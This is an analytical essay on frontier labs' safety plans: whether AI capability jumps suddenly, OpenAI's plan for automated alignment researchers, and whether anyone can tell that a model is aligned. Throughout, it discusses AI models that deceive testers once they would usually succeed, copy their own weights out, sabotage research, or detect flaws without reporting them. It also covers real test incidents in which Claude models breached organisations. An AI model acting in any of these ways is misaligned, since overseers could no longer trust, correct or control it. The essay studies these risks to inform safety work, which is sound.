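The historical argument is that jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to make progress. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving something, the work splits into many smaller problems. If these depend on each other, solving one leaves the rest as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, total progress is the sum of many contributions, which rarely all jump at once. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Shah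 and colleagues cite a search by Katja Grace and others for exceptionally fast progress in the past, which found several events that each equalled more than a century of ordinary progress on at least one measure. Given how thoroughly the group had searched, Grace concluded that the chance of a jump in AI is relatively low.

This is good evidence that the next model won't bring a large jump, but weaker evidence that no model in a long series will. If each new generation had a 2% chance of a large jump (an invented figure), a company would have an 18% chance of meeting at least one in ten generations. The history also covers technologies in which most jumps were welcome, so nobody needed to be sure of avoiding them. The argument about many separate streams of work is weaker for a change of training method that improves nearly everything a model does. Shah and colleagues accept that such a change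 could be a discontinuous improvement, though they think it unlikely.

The strongest evidence that AI capability grows gradually is AI's own record, for which Shah and colleagues cite three studies. In the first, researchers extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power and predicted scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points. The second predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. The third found that something like general competence rises smoothly as computing power grows 100,000-fold.

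The 20-point error means that a model researchers expect to pass half of its tests might pass 70%. Shah and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. That is a long time to be this unsure, although testing models at shorter intervals would narrow the error.

Performance on a single task is much less predictable than average performance across tasks. Researchers use "emergence" for abilities that are missing in small models and appear in larger ones. Shah and colleagues searched reports of emergence and found that most of the jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points, and only a few went from around chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made one of these on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made another on a test whose designers had chosen it because language models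 did badly on it. Both followed roughly tenfold or somewhat larger increases in computing power, and developers rarely take such large steps at once.

Some researchers go further and argue that emergence is mostly an artefact of how ability is measured. If a test gives marks for a ten-step problem only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of the problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The score rises sharply even though the skill improves gradually, and a test that gave marks for each step would show no jump.

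Shah and colleagues do not rely on this argument, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, and researchers tend to find the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. This seems right, and it matters a lot for safety. A model would have to get a long chain of steps right to escape from its developer's computers, as in the ten-step problem. Slow gains in reliability could therefore bring a fairly sudden gain in its ability to carry out a dangerous plan, which the all-or-nothing score would show accurately.

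They also add a caveat about elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of an existing model. Most academic studies keep the surrounding software fixed and change only the size of the model, but better software and further training can add a lot of capability for relatively little computing power. A company would use a new method of this kind deliberately, but a user might discover one that works on models already on sale. Large numbers of people would then suddenly have capabilities that no one had tested for safety.

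The third supporting argument is that specific stories about future jumps are unconvincing. The one that Shah and colleagues take most seriously is a threshold effect, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare there. This repeats the argument from history, so the third argument adds little. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that insights and feedback loops could make AI progress explosive. Shah and colleagues agree about the feedback loops but deny that one would produce a jump relative to inputs.

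Mowshowitz objects that a steady rise in capability need not produce a steady change in behaviour. He expects thresholds to matter a great deal, because new strategies can suddenly become worth trying. A model that slowly gets better at deceiving its testers has little reason to try while it would usually be caught, and much more reason once it would usually succeed. The testers would see no warning before its behaviour changed. This criticism is harder to answer than the others because data on scores don't bear on it.

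### OpenAI's two worlds

OpenAI wrote about the same danger earlier and in much less detail. In its August 2022 post on alignment research, it said it expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous". It listed the risk of major discontinuities or paradigm shifts as a limitation of its approach, since most of the lessons from aligning models like InstructGPT might then not be directly useful. The post includes no plan for that case.

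By March 2025, OpenAI had published its general view of progress in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a discontinuous world, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave the example of its language model GPT-2, which it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious uses.

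OpenAI now sees AI development as continuous, with the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one, so it releases models one after another and studies how people use them, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In its view, releasing a model "aids rather than opposes safety".

A great deal therefore depends on whether capability will jump suddenly, and OpenAI gave little evidence about this. It said that models had grown steadily more useful over the years, but offered no literature survey comparable to Google DeepMind's. Its conclusion also suits a company that sells access to its models, which is a reason to want more evidence.

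Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of its safety history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* summarised his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts welcomed the caution given what people knew at the time. If Brundage is right, that caution didn't come from believing in a sudden AGI moment, so OpenAI's move away from that belief is no reason to give up the caution.

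Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The fears about GPT-2 turned out to be wrong, but he thought the point of a gradual release was to find that out while the company could still switch the model off. He supported iterative deployment for the time being, but thought it works only if a company uses it partly to decide when to stop.

He also doubted that progress had been continuous so far, and listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and Deep Research (its research agent) as plausible jumps. He most feared a future change in which safety techniques stop working just as their failure becomes far more dangerous, since the same gain in capability could cause both.

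### What "continuous" means

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* focused on the word "continuous". It appeared in a series of single-author pieces that don't speak for MIRI as a whole. According to the piece, forecasters call progress continuous when a new observation lies on the trend they would have drawn through the past data, so continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

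OpenAI seemed to use "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, since it treated continuity as a reason to think that trial and error would be safe. But in the same post it expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The MIRI writer thought this prediction was reasonable, but that it depended on new processes such as AI improving itself and could not come from extending existing trends. The post was confusing in either sense of the word. Even if OpenAI meant "on trend", being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe.

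The charge mostly doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's paper, because Shah and colleagues say what their curve is continuous in. Google DeepMind tests its techniques at intervals measured by inputs, and it accepts that the intervals may shrink to days. OpenAI gives another reason for releasing models in steps, which is that society needs time to adapt, and that depends on calendar time. In the worked case above, Google DeepMind's assumption still holds in the hundredfold year, but schools, courts and employers face four years of change in one.

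OpenAI's outlook has since become more alarming. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that if AI development continues on its present path, systems in the next few years would probably bring further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and increasingly drive their own development. He was writing about change over several years, so he may not have meant sudden jumps. But he also feared that no one was prepared for the consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradual releases give society time to adjust.

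### What would count as a jump

Two measures from 2026 seem to conflict on whether capability has jumped suddenly. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark in March 2026, and a revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* a month later put the best score by a leading model at 0.50%. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation reported that this Anthropic model had reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% under its standard conditions on 3 September, doubling the best score in six weeks.

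The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimated the trend at about 15 points a year using data to the end of 2025 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*), and at 14 using data to 1 September 2026. So GPT-6 Astra was close to trend on the index, although it doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-3.

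Judged by the three conditions that Shah and colleagues set, the index is the better guide, because their assumption concerns general capability. A leap on one benchmark is a narrow surprise of the kind they expect to handle. But an index that pools many tests will look smooth even if several of them jump, as long as they don't all jump together. It can also hide a change of pace. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived around then. Inside OpenAI, the change felt larger than the steeper slope in published scores. Pachocki recalls that after the first results, in mid-2023, he and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

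GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test, which is well short of reliable, so the result doesn't meet Google DeepMind's description of a dangerous jump. But on the same day, the foundation also tested the same model with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, and it scored 99.9%, 37 points higher. This is an example of the caveat about elicitation, and it means that even the size of a jump depends on how the testers ran the test.

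The benchmark is narrow, but it matters because Shah and colleagues cited an earlier version of it when they left one risk, goal drift, for future work. Goal drift is the possibility that a model learns so much while it is running that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. They postponed it partly because models seemed poor at learning new things on the spot, and they cited ARC-AGI as a test of that skill that is easy for people and hard for AI. They wanted the company to keep monitoring the skill so that it would notice when goal drift became more plausible.

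The foundation has since scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, so one of the observations behind the delay no longer holds. Solving puzzles is very different from rethinking one's goals, and Shah and colleagues had other reasons for the delay, including the limited step-by-step reasoning that current designs allow. They named no score at which the delay should end.

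The index suggests that progress in 2026 was on trend, while ARC-AGI-3 shows a jump. Neither measure is enough to tell whether approximate continuity in Google DeepMind's sense has held, because both show scores by date. A proper test would compare capability with the computing power and research effort behind each model, which neither measure includes.

### If the assumption fails

In its section on continuity, Google DeepMind promises no action after a large jump. Shah and colleagues say emergency efforts might deal with a few surprises after they happen, but call this expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. They make a firmer statement about a related assumption, that AI will continue to develop through large-scale learning and search. If a new paradigm replaced this one, they would "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They expect a large enough paradigm change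 to threaten continuity too, so this statement covers one possible cause of a jump. It doesn't cover a jump within the present paradigm, and it doesn't commit them to stopping.

OpenAI promised less. In the 2025 post it said that it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold, and that evidence from more capable systems could lead it to change its approach. It also listed what it might do if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, such as limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools an AI had developed but not the AI itself. These responses could apply to any dangerous model, and OpenAI didn't connect them with a sudden jump in capability. Pachocki's later promise to withhold scaling "as needed" isn't tied to a jump either.

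A model that suddenly became much more capable might also cross a threshold in its developer's frontier safety policy. But the safeguards this would trigger don't settle whether the company should keep relying on lessons from earlier models.

Mowshowitz accepted that a plan for a sudden jump can't be as detailed as the main one, but he wanted Google to have it ready beforehand. He read the current plan as amounting to pushing "the big red alarm button". Someone still has to decide who may push it, when, and what happens afterwards, and he expected heavy pressure not to push it.

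## AI that is too dangerous before it can help with alignment research

OpenAI has built its plans around automated safety researchers since 2022, and Google DeepMind would need them if AI progress became very fast. The idea is to align one AI system well enough that it can help to solve the remaining alignment problems. This fails if any system capable enough to help is already capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI admitted this possibility in its August 2022 post, writing that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

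### From human feedback to automated researchers

OpenAI's plan started with human feedback, which works only while people can judge a model's answers. People miss mistakes in long programs and scientific papers, so OpenAI wanted to train other models to help them. It had already trained one to criticise summaries, and its comments helped people find 50% more flaws on average.

OpenAI hoped to extend this through recursive reward modelling. Researchers train an assistant to help people judge a task, which should be easier than doing it. A person and the assistant then supervise a new system on a harder task, and the researchers repeat the process on harder and harder tasks.

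The last part of OpenAI's plan was to train AI to do alignment research, so that people would spend more time reviewing research and less time producing it. OpenAI thought it would probably be very hard to find an alignment method that kept working however capable AI became. It would settle for a system that could make faster progress on alignment than people could and help align its own successors.

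Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work at the time, had argued for this in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is useful to customers. Leike's version is an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. In December 2022, he wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the system wouldn't need internet access, much knowledge of biology or physics, memory between tasks, or goals of its own. It wouldn't even have to report every flaw in a proposal, as long as people had another way to find the ones it left out.

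In its Superalignment announcement of July 2023, OpenAI said its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It planned to run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align increasingly capable systems, up to superintelligence. OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year.

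Leike explained the plan in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). After two years, he wanted the team to know which techniques could align the automated researcher. He wanted the researcher to be mostly finished after three years, in mid-2026, and the fourth year to go to work on superintelligence. The plan assumed that models would become capable enough. The team had tried hard to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, but Leike said it wasn't smart enough.

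### Four things the plan needs

The plan works only if all of these are true:

1. Present methods, or extensions of them, can align a system capable enough to help with alignment research.
2. AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
3. People can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it.
4. Automation helps safety research at least as much as it helps research that makes AI more capable.

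OpenAI says its approach would fail if AI that is "not properly aligned" becomes dangerous before AI becomes useful for alignment research. A system capable of serious harm would still be a good research assistant if it were properly aligned. If the first useful system is too weak to do much harm, poor alignment only wastes some work. If it could do serious harm, people have to align it properly before they can use it, without any help from AI, which is the problem OpenAI hoped to avoid.

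Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. If the four premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 96% for the plan to reach 85%. They are probably linked, and he allowed for changes to the plan along the way, but 85% is still a very confident estimate for a plan with this many parts. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave 15%, though that was the chance of the team succeeding within four years.

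Google DeepMind's plan depends less on these premises. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a help and don't aim to build an automated researcher. If automation helped less than they hoped, they could still carry out the rest of their plan, but more slowly.

### Aligning the helper

Leike's optimism about present methods came mostly from results. When he began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, he thought it was reasonably likely to fail. But it worked on InstructGPT with about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 rounds of training, few enough for people to label every round by hand. He warned in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* against getting carried away by these results, because AI wasn't yet smarter than people.

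An automated researcher must be more trustworthy than a chatbot because its work shapes the next generation of AI. Leike told Filan that a clever system could present its results in a way that would give it more power if people put them into practice. Leike's team therefore had to distinguish a system that really wanted to help from one that was pretending.

Anthropic has since described what would happen if its models were misaligned in a way that led them to sabotage research or hold back effort. At best, researchers would lose an enormous amount of help because they couldn't trust their best tools, and at worst they would trust the tools anyway and not notice the damage.

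A company that has carefully tested one automated researcher may still know rather little about how thousands of them will behave together. Leike imagined the equivalent of millions of extra researchers, but in work that Anthropic summarised on its *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents with a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

Testing a single model can go wrong too. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Anthropic said in its assessment that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, and found that the biased reasoning involved has decreased over time across its released models. The incidents show that a company with a large alignment team, which Leike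 had by then joined, released models it believed were better aligned than they were, though they don't prove that present methods can't align a useful system.

### Whether help comes before danger

A good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think hard about how AI might go wrong. Filan suggested to Leike that this combination of skills might itself be dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for a system with these skills to solve if OpenAI had managed to align it.

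Researchers at MIRI make a more general version of the objection. They think good alignment research requires "consequentialist reasoning", which means working out which actions lead to a goal by modelling their effects. A system good at this could use it to gain power as easily as to do research.

Leike replied that the system doesn't need long-run goals, because people can give it small tasks with clear limits. They might hand it a paper they have just written and ask it to suggest the next few experiments, or ask it to write the code for an experiment or describe what the results show. A fixed recipe would combine the pieces. The system would only have to do well over the next few thousand words, and people would judge each suggestion as it came instead of waiting years to learn whether the project had succeeded.

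OpenAI had recently used this kind of training on mathematics, and found that rewarding each correct step in a solution worked much better than rewarding only the right final answer. Leike wasn't sure that this training would stay competitive in the long run, but he thought that mattered less for an automated researcher than for a commercial chatbot, which would lose customers if safer training made it less capable. An automated researcher only has to be useful to the company that runs it.

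Filan doubted that the small tasks were really small, because a researcher has to keep the whole problem in mind to choose the next experiment well. Leike agreed, but said that people could write the larger goal into the instructions without training the system on whether it eventually achieved that goal. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on developers keeping to it, and a company in a hurry can switch to longer tasks. By 2026 researchers were testing agents that work on one question for six days, and Hubinger thinks that training on long real-world tasks is the most likely source of dangerous misalignment.

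Some systems could clearly help without being dangerous. Leike's example was a program that finds mathematical proofs. It would speed up alignment research that relies on formal mathematics, and nobody would have to trust it because a simple checker could confirm each proof. But much alignment work is not like this, and the harder a task is for a machine to check, the more it needs the general skills that worried Filan.

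Leike called it an empirical question whether models will be able to help with alignment research before they become too dangerous. He proposed measuring how much each new model helps with that research and how good it is at the skills that would make it dangerous, chiefly lying consistently and "self-exfiltration". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers, by breaking through security or persuading an engineer to send them.

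This comes much closer to a usable signpost than the sentence in the 2022 post, because it specifies something people could observe with every new model. Leike did not say at what level the danger would outweigh the help. He thought outsiders should check the company's work, since people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

Filan asked what would happen if, after four years, models were capable enough but the techniques for aligning them weren't ready. Leike said the team would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal, then consider whether the world could get more time, or whether the approach was misguided and the team should change it. He agreed that this was a pretty high-level answer. He was also talking about a missed deadline, and neither he nor OpenAI said what the company would do if models became too dangerous before they could help with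 alignment research.

### Checking the work

Leike argues that judging work is easier than producing it. Anyone can compare two smartphones, but few people can build one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he applied this to research, using the review process at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment, two separate committees reviewing the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject them.

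That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, since reviewers can miss the same problems. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere chose not to rely on blind peer review at all in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), because they considered peer review overstretched, erratic and often poor.

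The time people spend checking AI's work also limits how much the plan can increase their output. Leike hoped that AI would take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which would multiply the output of the people who did the rest by 100 or 1,000. Those figures leave out checking. If AI does a share p of the work, and checking it takes a fraction c of the time people would have needed to do it, their output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p × c).

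| Time to check, as a share of the time to do | 90% automated | 99% automated | 99.9% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2% (the NeurIPS figure) | 9 times | 46 times | 77 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If people can check alignment research as quickly as reviewers check papers at NeurIPS, the plan to automate that research still works very well. But if checking takes half as long as doing the research, almost complete automation only doubles what people can achieve, unless they trust other AI systems to do the checking.

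Checking also has to be accurate, and critics of the plan think this is its weakest point. Reviewers who pick the most convincing proposals from a large number are likely to pick some with convincing mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. Reviewers recognise all 10 but also wrongly accept 5% of the other 990. They accept about 60 proposals, and only one in six would work. For two-thirds of the accepted proposals to work, reviewers would have to wrongly accept only 0.5% of the bad ones.

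Leike answered that the same problem applies to human research. If people can't recognise a good solution, someone who finds one will never convince anybody else to use it, and every developer will have to solve alignment alone. This seems right, so evidence that solutions are hard to check would be bad for every plan, including those that don't involve automation. But people can ask a human colleague how they came up with an idea, and the colleague rarely has a reason to deceive them. People may not be able to rely on either of these with an AI system.

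He also accepted that deliberate deception makes work harder to review. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains a trap can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch might be quicker than reviewing it.

OpenAI's method for testing this was to have people or a model add a subtle flaw to a good answer, show reviewers one version or the other at random, and count how often they noticed the flaw. The team can also train a copy of the model to tell flawed answers from good ones, then compare how often the copy succeeds with how often the original model mentions the flaw when asked for criticism. A large gap would mean that the model can detect flaws it doesn't report. In 2022, Leike found the gap surprisingly small, but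 he was worried that it didn't shrink as models grew.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. AI and human researchers might find no solution and know it. Its greater concern is systematic errors that nobody notices. It argues that alignment research includes important tasks without clear right answers, that many of these are hard to supervise, and that people and AI will overlook the same mistakes. The developer would then build the next system, wrongly confident that it is aligned. Under OpenAI's plan, that system would help to align the one after it, so the mistake could carry forward.

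### Who gains more from automation

Most of what alignment researchers do is ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code, training models and looking at graphs. Leike conceded in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that automating this work means building a general AI researcher, which other people will use to make AI more capable. By then, he wrote, the explosion in AI progress would already have started, and alignment research might have to move very quickly to keep up.

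He gave several reasons to think safety would still come out ahead. Other people will automate AI research as soon as they can, whatever the alignment team does. A large new model takes months to train, and the alignment team can use the current one in the meantime. And the alignment field is so small that the same amount of help to both sides would benefit it more.

This last argument depends on what "equally" means. If a field has 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive, capabilities research stays ten times as large. If companies instead add 10,000 AI researchers to each side, the totals become 10,100 and 11,000, which are nearly equal. Leike expected something like the second case, in which companies turn computing power directly into research. The balance then depends on how a company divides its computing power.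 If it split 20,000 AI researchers in the proportion OpenAI promised in 2023, with 20% for alignment, the totals would be 4,100 and 17,000. That ratio of about one to four is better than one to ten, but it requires the company to keep its promise while its competitors put everything into capabilities.

A reader of the essay raised a different problem, that alignment work might always lag behind capabilities. Researchers often can't fix a fault until they have a model that shows it. If the lag stays the same length while capabilities speed up, the capability gap between the newest systems and those people know how to align will grow. The ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers doesn't settle whether this happens. Mowshowitz, responding critically to the 2023 announcement in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and staff but couldn't see how the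 plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

Leike divided alignment work into engineering, such as setting up and running experiments, and deciding what to investigate, which is hard in a field whose experts disagree about the most promising directions. He expected the wider field to automate engineering without his help. He saw his team's job as automating the decisions, because he thought that would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

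### What happened in 2026

By 2026 AI agents had become good at the engineering part of AI research. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported a new kind of test called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have been hard on a rival attempt at their own question, but they also knew that question far better than an outside reviewer would.

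Anthropic had better results with tasks that come with a score. In April it reported that agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented this kind of work as a possible way for alignment to keep up, since Anthropic's models were already helping to develop their successors.

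In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported a larger experiment. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), without making the model much less capable. They proposed training methods and data, tested them, and tried again. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

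For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score on deception and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started out honest 60% of the time, the agents would have raised that to 94% and the humans to 68%. Much of the difference may come from the rules, because the agents could keep testing and revising while the people had to produce a finished method in one go. The agents' result is still striking, and giving them human ideas to start from didn't improve it.

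The faults in this experiment were already measured by public benchmarks. Alignment is difficult in large part because deception is hard to measure in a model that hides it well. The agents showed that they can improve a score quickly, but it remains open whether they can help when nobody knows what to score.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its frontier safety policy. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled person a few days.

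| Date in 2026 | Work or announcement | How anyone measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Agents had six days on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded them | Engineering complete, little progress on the questions |
| August | *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | Agents and 28 researchers designed fixes for ten known faults | The agents' best fixes beat the researchers' |
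| 1 September | OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI applied its own safety policy | First model at the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| 6 September | OpenAI's "automated research intern" | OpenAI used its own measurements | Tasks of a few days, under human direction |

The five-day gap between the dates is weak evidence that OpenAI's AI became dangerous before it became useful, because the company chose when to publish. OpenAI's claim about the intern also concerns AI research in general, and its target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028. The definition leaves open whether the system helps alignment as much as capabilities.

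The Critical rating is relevant to Leike's proposal because breaking through computer security is one of the skills he wanted to measure. It doesn't cover the others, such as lying consistently or persuading an engineer to hand over the weights. It also measures what Astra can do for a skilled attacker, not whether Astra would attack its own developer. The 2022 condition was about models that are dangerous "if not properly aligned", so a high rating for hacking meets only half of it.

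Whether help came first depends on what counts as help. Agents that do engineering and fix measurable faults arrived before any model was rated Critical. Anthropic's first result came out in April, more than four months before OpenAI's rating. This is evidence for Leike's view that AI can be useful well before it is extremely dangerous, but he expected others to automate that part of the work. He thought deciding what to investigate mattered more. Only one of these four results tests whether AI can do that. It came out in July and was poor, and a model was rated Critical within two months.

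That is somewhat bad news for the plan, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's condition has been met. The July study used Claude Opus 4.8, with an extra run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are older than Astra, which might do much better on the same questions. The two papers also test AI research in general, and a study of open alignment problems might get different results.

The words "too dangerous" are also a problem. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after rating it Critical, with restrictions on its use, so the company evidently judged the danger manageable. If a company can always add restrictions and carry on, no model will ever be too dangerous to use, and the 2022 condition can't be met.

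The comparison Leike described in 2023 would avoid most of these difficulties. The same model would answer open alignment questions, with outside experts grading its answers, and be tested for deception and self-exfiltration at the same time. None of the four results in the table includes both kinds of test. OpenAI would also have to say beforehand how much danger it would accept for how much help, which it has not done in any of the documents that set out the plan.

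## Losing the means to tell whether a model is aligned

A company could test a new model for deception in every way Leike proposed, find none, and still not know whether the model is aligned, because a model that deceived well enough would produce the same results. Finding that nobody can tell whether a model is aligned would leave the company in a different position from finding that nobody can align it.

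A company that has watched its model misbehave and failed to correct it has evidence to show its board, and few people there would argue for a release. A release is harder to argue against when the company can't tell whether the model is aligned, because its tests come back clean or inconclusive. The model may be perfectly safe, and anyone who wants to release it can point out that nobody has found anything wrong.

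Anthropic's 2023 signpost, safety techniques that keep failing, is about models that nobody can align. Other laboratory documents depend more on how sure people can be that a model is aligned, and a company can become less sure of this even as its models improve.

### What OpenAI counted as solving the problem

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it set a goal of solving the alignment problem in four years. It wrote in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. If OpenAI didn't reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let it and the community "plan appropriately".

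This standard is demanding because a training method that really did align superintelligence would still fall short if OpenAI couldn't show other people that it worked. OpenAI also gave the judgement to people outside the company, which laboratories rarely do. But the community has no membership list and no way of voting. Some of its members expect alignment to take decades and others think the problem is imaginary, so OpenAI could always find some who were convinced and some who weren't. "Plan appropriately" could mean anything from starting a new research programme to halting, and OpenAI only hoped that its findings would make such planning possible.

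In another footnote, OpenAI named two assumptions that might break down as models improved: that what models learn in training carries over well to real use, and that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. If either fails, good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence of what a model will do later.

The team planned to gain its confidence by training the model, validating it, and then stress-testing the whole process. In the interview with Filan, Leike said he kept validation separate from training because researchers who select models for passing a test end up with models that pass it, whether or not the models are aligned. So they need some tests that never influence training. He also suggested training two models by different methods, checking each with the method used to train the other, and comparing their answers.

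For the stress test, the team would deliberately train a model to lie consistently in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and just shake your hand once inside. The test would measure how much help the model needs to get past the checks. Leike thought consistent lying was not that easy, and wanted to make it harder still. If a little training was enough to produce a liar that passed every check, researchers would know that passing those checks meant very little. Leike didn't give a threshold for how much training should be needed.

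### A billion dollars a week

Leike told Filan that one of his biggest worries was that people wouldn't really know how aligned their systems were. He said the case where everyone agrees that a system isn't aligned enough is fairly easy, because the company won't deploy it. The frightening case, he said, is a system that is "probably fine" but still worries a few experts, when the company could earn, say, a billion dollars a week by releasing it. The company holds off for a week, then another, while the experts look into some things, find nothing conclusive, and ask for more time.

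After three months the delay has cost about 13 billion dollars, a figure everybody in the company can understand. But the experts may still have the same doubts as on the first day, because they haven't found a problem and can't show that there isn't one.

Filan pointed out that the situation might be even worse, because if the company could be using the system for alignment research, holding it back would also delay safety work. Leike agreed. The people most worried about alignment would then have their own reason to go ahead, and the company would lose some of its strongest advocates for waiting.

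Leike's answer was to get really good at measuring how aligned systems are. That is the right remedy if measurement improves in time, but it doesn't help a company whose measurements are getting worse, and Leike didn't say how long such a company should wait.

### The gap between detecting and reporting

One measurement he had in mind compares the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it reports when asked.

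He preferred planting flaws to a common alternative called sandwiching, in which people who know little about a subject, such as law, work with an AI system while experts check whether it has misled them. Experts are sometimes wrong, and in alignment research they disagree so much that nobody has a reliable set of answers to check against. Experimenters who plant a flaw themselves know which version is worse. In some early trials at OpenAI, people who couldn't program didn't even know what to ask the system about a piece of code.

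Once the flaws are in place, a randomised trial measures how much the model's criticism helps people. Reviewers see either the original or the flawed version, with or without the criticism. The gap, which is measured separately, is the share of flaws that a copy of the model detects after training to spot them, minus the share that the ordinary model mentions in its criticism.

Suppose researchers plant flaws in 100 programs. Reviewers find 30 of them working alone and 65 with the model's criticism. The trained copy, shown both versions of each program, picks out the flawed one 90 times. Guessing would be right half the time, so 90 correct picks is what you'd expect if it recognised 80 flaws and guessed on the other 20. The ordinary model's criticism mentions 60 flaws, so the gap is 80 minus 60, or 20 flaws that the model could recognise but didn't mention.

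A company that ran only the randomised trial would be pleased that the criticism more than doubled the number of flaws people found, and would know nothing about the 20.

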